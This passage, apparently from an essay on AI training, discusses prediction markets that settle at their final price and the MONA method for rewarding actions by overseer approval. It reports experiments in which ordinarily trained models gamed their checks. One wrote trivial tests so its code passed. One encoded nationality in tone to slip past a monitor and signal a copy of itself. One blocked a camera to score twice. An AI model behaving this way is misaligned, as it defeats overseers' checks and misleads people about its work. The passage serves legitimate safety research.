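This is highest, on average, when p equals the person's expected value of q. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the policy was wise, and expects further evidence to move the last forecast to either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. The expected last forecast is 60 per cent, so the person does best by reporting their honest belief.

The argument holds only if the last forecaster knows more than the earlier ones and reports honestly. People must also expect later forecasters to weigh the evidence properly. If someone believes the probability is 60 per cent but expects a confident essay to mislead everybody and push the last forecast to 75, that person earns the most by reporting 75, because the market pays people to predict the last forecast even when it is a shared mistake.

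*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises a similar doubt about ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, calling them bubbles without a fundamental value. It describes a market that forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The repeat studies took too long, so the organisers settled the market at its last prices, and 75 per cent of its predictions turned out to be right. This accuracy is no evidence that settling at the final price works, because the traders had expected real results to decide their winnings.

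### Should training reward the plan or the result?

Rewarding a model for whatever turns out well can teach it plans that work for reasons nobody understands or would accept. This is the main objection to waiting for outcomes, which a developer who distrusts both raters and critics might prefer to do. In *MONA* (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each action by how sensible it looks to an overseer who is not shown what it led to.

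Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it. If r₁ is the immediate reward and later ones count for a little less at each step, the action's credit is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An early action that weakens a later check therefore gets credit when the model passes that check. Under MONA, the credit is only

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

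Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards at each step for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the model never saw.

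In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions. In the third setting, a simple grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the game ended once a camera saw this. Given a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and score twice under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

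However, a model trained with MONA will rarely discover a good plan if its overseer cannot see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned it under MONA. MONA also does not address bad behaviour that takes only one step, such as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

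People who favour training on outcomes can reply that overseers' foresight is poor. Expert reviewers overrated the AI's research ideas on paper, and shoppers gave good ratings for promises that proved false. A model trained on approval alone may learn to write plans that look promising, which Liang and colleagues' hindsight training is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues answer that flattery in a single reply is the easier problem and better oversight should solve it, whereas training with hindsight encourages schemes that unfold over many steps. They also point out that the overseer can take time to consult prediction markets or run a whole research project, as long as it does not use the actual result of the model's action.

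One of their experiments bears directly on hindsight. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval of each rewritten application with the decision a fixed copy of the model made on it. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to that copy through the tone of its text. This failure depended on a measured result that rewarded something people did not want. A model helping someone buy a television has little to exploit in this way, because the set either has an 8K picture or does not. It would have a great deal to exploit if a year of its advice were scored by whether the user keeps coming back.

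Outcomes therefore seem to be the better reward for short tasks with a trustworthy check, while approval seems safer for long tasks in which the model can influence what gets measured. A developer could also combine the two by using outcomes to identify overseers and critics with good foresight, then rewarding the model only for their approval. But if the developer keeps choosing overseers by how well the model's own plans turn out, the model could regain some of the incentive to manipulate the results.
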